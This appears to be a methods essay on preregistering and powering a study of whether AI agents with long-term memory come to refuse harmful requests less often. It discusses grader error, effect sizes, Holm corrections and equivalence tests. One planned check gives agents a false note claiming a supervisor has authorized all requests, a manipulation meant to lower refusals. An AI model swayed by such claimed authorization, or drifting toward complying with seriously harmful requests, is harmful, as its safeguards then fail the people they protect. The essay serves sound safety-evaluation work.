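The grader must make similar errors in both groups. Sharma and Lall (2026), in *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?*, compared two ways of giving a model information from past conversations and found that the grading model credited short answers more readily than answers written as lists. The first author regraded most of the questions on which the grader had marked only one system correct, without knowing which system wrote each answer. The gap between the systems grew from 0.5 points to between 1.7 and 2.6. An error that large could create or hide the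 drift the hypothetical team is looking for.

A small human check wouldn't find such an error. If the grader mislabels about 5% of replies, the estimated difference in its error rate between groups would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 100 human labels per group, and about 1 point with 1,000. As in Sharma and Lall's study, the primary test uses the registered grader's labels, and the team reports how the human labels would change the result.

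The team also needs a careful rule for missing replies, because agents with long prompts may hit the length limit more often. Thomas and colleagues recommend registering a rate of invalid replies above which researchers abandon a model. The drift team could set this at 1% in either group. With 1% of replies missing in each group, the gap could still differ by 2 points depending on which group's missing replies the team counts as refusals and which as compliance. The team should report the results both ways and use the pilot to find a length limit that almost no reply reaches.

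PCI Registered Reports, a peer-review service for registered reports, asks researchers to plan checks that don't depend on whether their hypothesis is true. The drift team plans two. The first is whether new runs refuse between 87.9% and 92.1% of requests, a prediction interval based on the pilot, in which new runs refused 90%. A result outside that range would suggest that the model or the grader had changed. For the second check, the team gives 20 more runs a false note saying that a supervisor has authorized all requests. If even this doesn't reduce refusals, the battery may not be sensitive enough to detect drift.

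Some changes to a plan are unavoidable. Sharma and Lall added a test, a larger dataset and a second answering model after seeing the results of two secondary tests but before seeing the primary result. They deposited these changes as an amendment and stated what they knew at the time, so readers can judge the added test separately. In the drift study, the team should treat any change made after comparing the groups as a deviation and report the original analysis beside the new one.

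Where the team deposits its plan also matters. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a study of long-term memory in agents, uses the commit history of a public repository as its preregistration record. This is convenient, but a repository's owner can rewrite its history. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) fixed the hypotheses and tests before the main run and logged every later change, but calls the record "self-attested, not a public preregistration".

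A public registry gives readers more to check. Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, registered an experiment on whether a language model avoids learning that its choices hurt others. The entry lists two versions of the analysis plan, with each file's upload date and digital fingerprint. Hua uploaded the first version six days after the experiment's listed start date. The document is dated the day before the start, so Hua may only have uploaded it late, but readers can see the dates and ask about the gap.

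### How many runs the study needs

In the pilot, each refusal category had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the correlation between categories is 0.3, the average of ten categories has a standard deviation of about 6.1 points. The team decides the smallest fall worth detecting is 0.4 standard deviations, or 2.4 points. With a fall of that size, agents that had failed to refuse 10% of these requests would fail to refuse 12.4%, an increase of about a quarter.

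For 80% power with one primary outcome at the 5% level, the number of runs per group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / 0.4² ≈ 98.1,

which rounds up to 99. If the team tested all 60 dimensions with a Bonferroni correction, 3.34 would replace 1.96 and it would need about 219. The additional 120 runs with memory would have to complete 24,000 tasks. The team starts 105 runs per group because it expects to lose up to 5% of them.

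Using the pilot's largest estimate in this formula would be a mistake, because estimates selected for their size tend to be exaggerated. PCI Registered Reports recommends basing power on the lowest available or meaningful estimate of an effect.

The runs with memory take most of the work, since the runs with unrelated text have no tasks to complete. The team could get the same power from 74 runs with memory and 148 with unrelated text. Equal groups are safer, though, because they keep the test more reliable if memory also makes scores more variable.

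The team should also work out the weakest result that could pass its test. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) used the records of 20 patients to compare three memory systems with rereading the source. If two methods gave different results for five patients, all in the predicted direction, the p-value would be 0.031. That is below 0.05 but above the study's first Holm cut-off of 0.0167. Passing that cut-off would have taken six patients, all in the predicted direction. In the drift study, the smallest fall that can be significant is about 1.7 points.

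A design with 99 runs has much less statistical power for outcomes other than the index. Once the index has passed its test, a true shift of 0.4 standard deviations in a secondary outcome has about a 66% chance of meeting Holm's strictest cut-off, assuming that chance errors in the two outcomes are unrelated. The exploratory dimensions can only suggest hypotheses for another study.

### Sentences written before the results

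Sharma and Lall wrote the paragraphs for possible outcomes before they saw the primary result, and then filled in the numbers. This is a good habit because a team that has just seen a disappointing result will struggle to describe it neutrally. The drift team registers the sentences below. Every row except the last applies only if both checks succeeded.

| Result | Sentence the team may write |
|---|---|
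| Refusals fall by 4.5 points (95% interval 2.8 to 6.2) | "Memory lowered refusals of seriously harmful requests by more than 2.4 points on average." |
| Refusals fall by 2.5 points (0.8 to 4.2) | "Memory lowered refusals, but the fall may be smaller than 2.4 points." |
| The index falls significantly, and only security passes among the secondary outcomes | "Memory lowered refusals and changed how strongly agents endorsed security. We did not detect changes in conformity or benevolence." |
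| Refusals fall by 1.2 points (interval from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 0.5) | "We did not detect a fall in refusals. A fall of 2.4 points remains possible." |
| Refusals fall by 0.3 points (one-sided 95% limit: a fall of 1.7) | "Any average fall in refusals was smaller than 2.4 points." |
| The index does not change significantly, but security has a p-value of 0.001 | "We did not detect a fall in refusals. We report the value scales without claiming that they changed." |
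| The index does not change significantly, but refusals to write fake reviews fall by 5 points (p = 0.0004) | "We did not detect a fall in the index. In an exploratory analysis, agents with memory refused fewer requests for fake reviews, and we will test this in new runs." |
| Refusals rise significantly | "Contrary to our prediction, memory raised refusals." The secondary outcomes remain untested. |
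| The planted memory has no detectable effect and the index does not change | "Our test did not detect a change that we had planted, so we draw no conclusion about drift." |

The first two rows separate whether refusals fell from whether they fell by enough to matter. Moon's study of how strongly language models respond to a stated confidence threshold shows why this is useful. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the rule) to 1 (following it exactly), the average response was 0.037 (p < 0.001). Moon had set bands for effect size in advance, and so could report that the effect was real but far too small to count as following the rule.

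*What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a study of how agents store and use memories, includes a minimum effect size in its test. To pass, one of its methods had to reduce harm by at least 10 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.05 and without lowering task accuracy by more than 3 points.

The team may find the sentence about fake reviews frustrating, because a p-value of 0.0004 would pass a Bonferroni correction over all 60 dimensions. But the team has already used its 5% error allowance on the index. If it also claimed drift whenever any dimension passed Bonferroni, its chance of a false claim could approach 10%.

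A team that wants to keep this option can divide the allowance in advance. It could test the index at 4% and reserve 1% for the 47 exploratory dimensions, each with a cut-off of about 0.0002. The index would then need 105 usable runs per group instead of 99, a small increase that would let the team confirm a very large surprise. The result for fake reviews would still miss the cut-off.

### When the index does not fall

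A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no change, but they may be equally compatible with a change that matters. In the fourth row of the table, refusals fell by 1.2 points with a p-value of about 0.17, but the interval includes a fall of 2.9 points. Even if memory really lowered refusals by 2.4 points, one study in five would fail to detect it.

An exact tie isn't enough to show equivalence either. In one of Sharma and Lall's secondary tests, two systems each answered 70% of 30 questions correctly, and the p-value was 1. Each system was right on four questions that the other got wrong, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −18 to +18 percentage points. Sharma and Lall rightly say that 30 questions are too few to establish equivalence.

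Hua's plan is less cautious. It begins with 40 runs per condition and stops if every planned comparison shows a difference of less than 10 percentage points. Hua would treat this as evidence that the behaviour does not emerge at a meaningful size. But if both rates are near 50%, the 95% interval around a difference between two groups of 40 is about ±22 points, and a true difference of 15 points would produce an estimate below 10 in roughly 30% of samples. The rule works better when nearly all runs make the same choice, because estimates then vary less. The plan also lets Hua double the sample when results are not near such an extreme and uncertainty remains substantial, but it doesn't define "substantial".

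To claim stability, the drift team has to rule out a fall of a size it named in advance. PCI Registered Reports recommends equivalence tests or Bayesian analyses for claims that nothing changed. Since the team is mainly worried about a fall, it can use a one-sided equivalence test, as Sharma and Lall did in their primary test. The team calculates a 95% limit for how far refusals might have fallen and checks that it is below 2.4 points. With 99 runs per group, a truly stable index would pass this test about 88% of the time. Ruling out a fall of 1.2 points with 80% power would take about 310 runs per group.

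Even a successful test would apply only to the average of the ten categories, in this model, with this memory system, after 200 tasks. Refusals in one category could drop from 90% to 80% and lower the index by only one point.

Vadnere and Lonarkar worded their null result well. They wrote that their claim about ambiguous memories "is not supported by this pilot at this sample size", which leaves open what a larger study would find.

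### Four exploratory findings on new runs

Suppose the index didn't change significantly, but four of the 47 exploratory dimensions passed the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10%. The team writes a second registration that names the four dimensions and the direction of each change. It then starts new agents, which build up their own memories. If the claim is about agents in general, the team could use the next model released.

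The team applies Holm's correction to the four tests, which keeps the chance of any false confirmation at or below 5%. A significant change in the opposite direction doesn't count as confirmation. The team needs about 140 runs per group to detect a shift of 0.4 standard deviations with 80% power at the strictest cut-off, 0.0125.

The results might look like this, with shifts in standard deviations:

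| Dimension | First study | Retest | Retest p-value | Holm cut-off | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals to write fake reviews | −0.50 | −0.34 | 0.004 | 0.0125 | yes |
| Tradition | −0.44 | −0.29 | 0.015 | 0.0167 | yes |
| Achievement | +0.38 | +0.26 | 0.031 | 0.025 | no |
| Humour | +0.40 | +0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | no |

The team can now claim that memory made the agents refuse less often to write fake reviews and weakened their attachment to tradition. The team should report the retest estimates, because selection exaggerated the earlier ones.

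The other two changes are unconfirmed but may still be real. If the true rise in achievement was 0.25, a retest with 140 runs per group would have only about a 34% chance of meeting the strictest cut-off.

The team must not combine the old runs with the new ones to gain power. If it did, all four dimensions in this example would pass Holm's correction, including humour, which would have a p-value of about 0.015. But most of the evidence for humour would come from the runs that had led the team to pick it.
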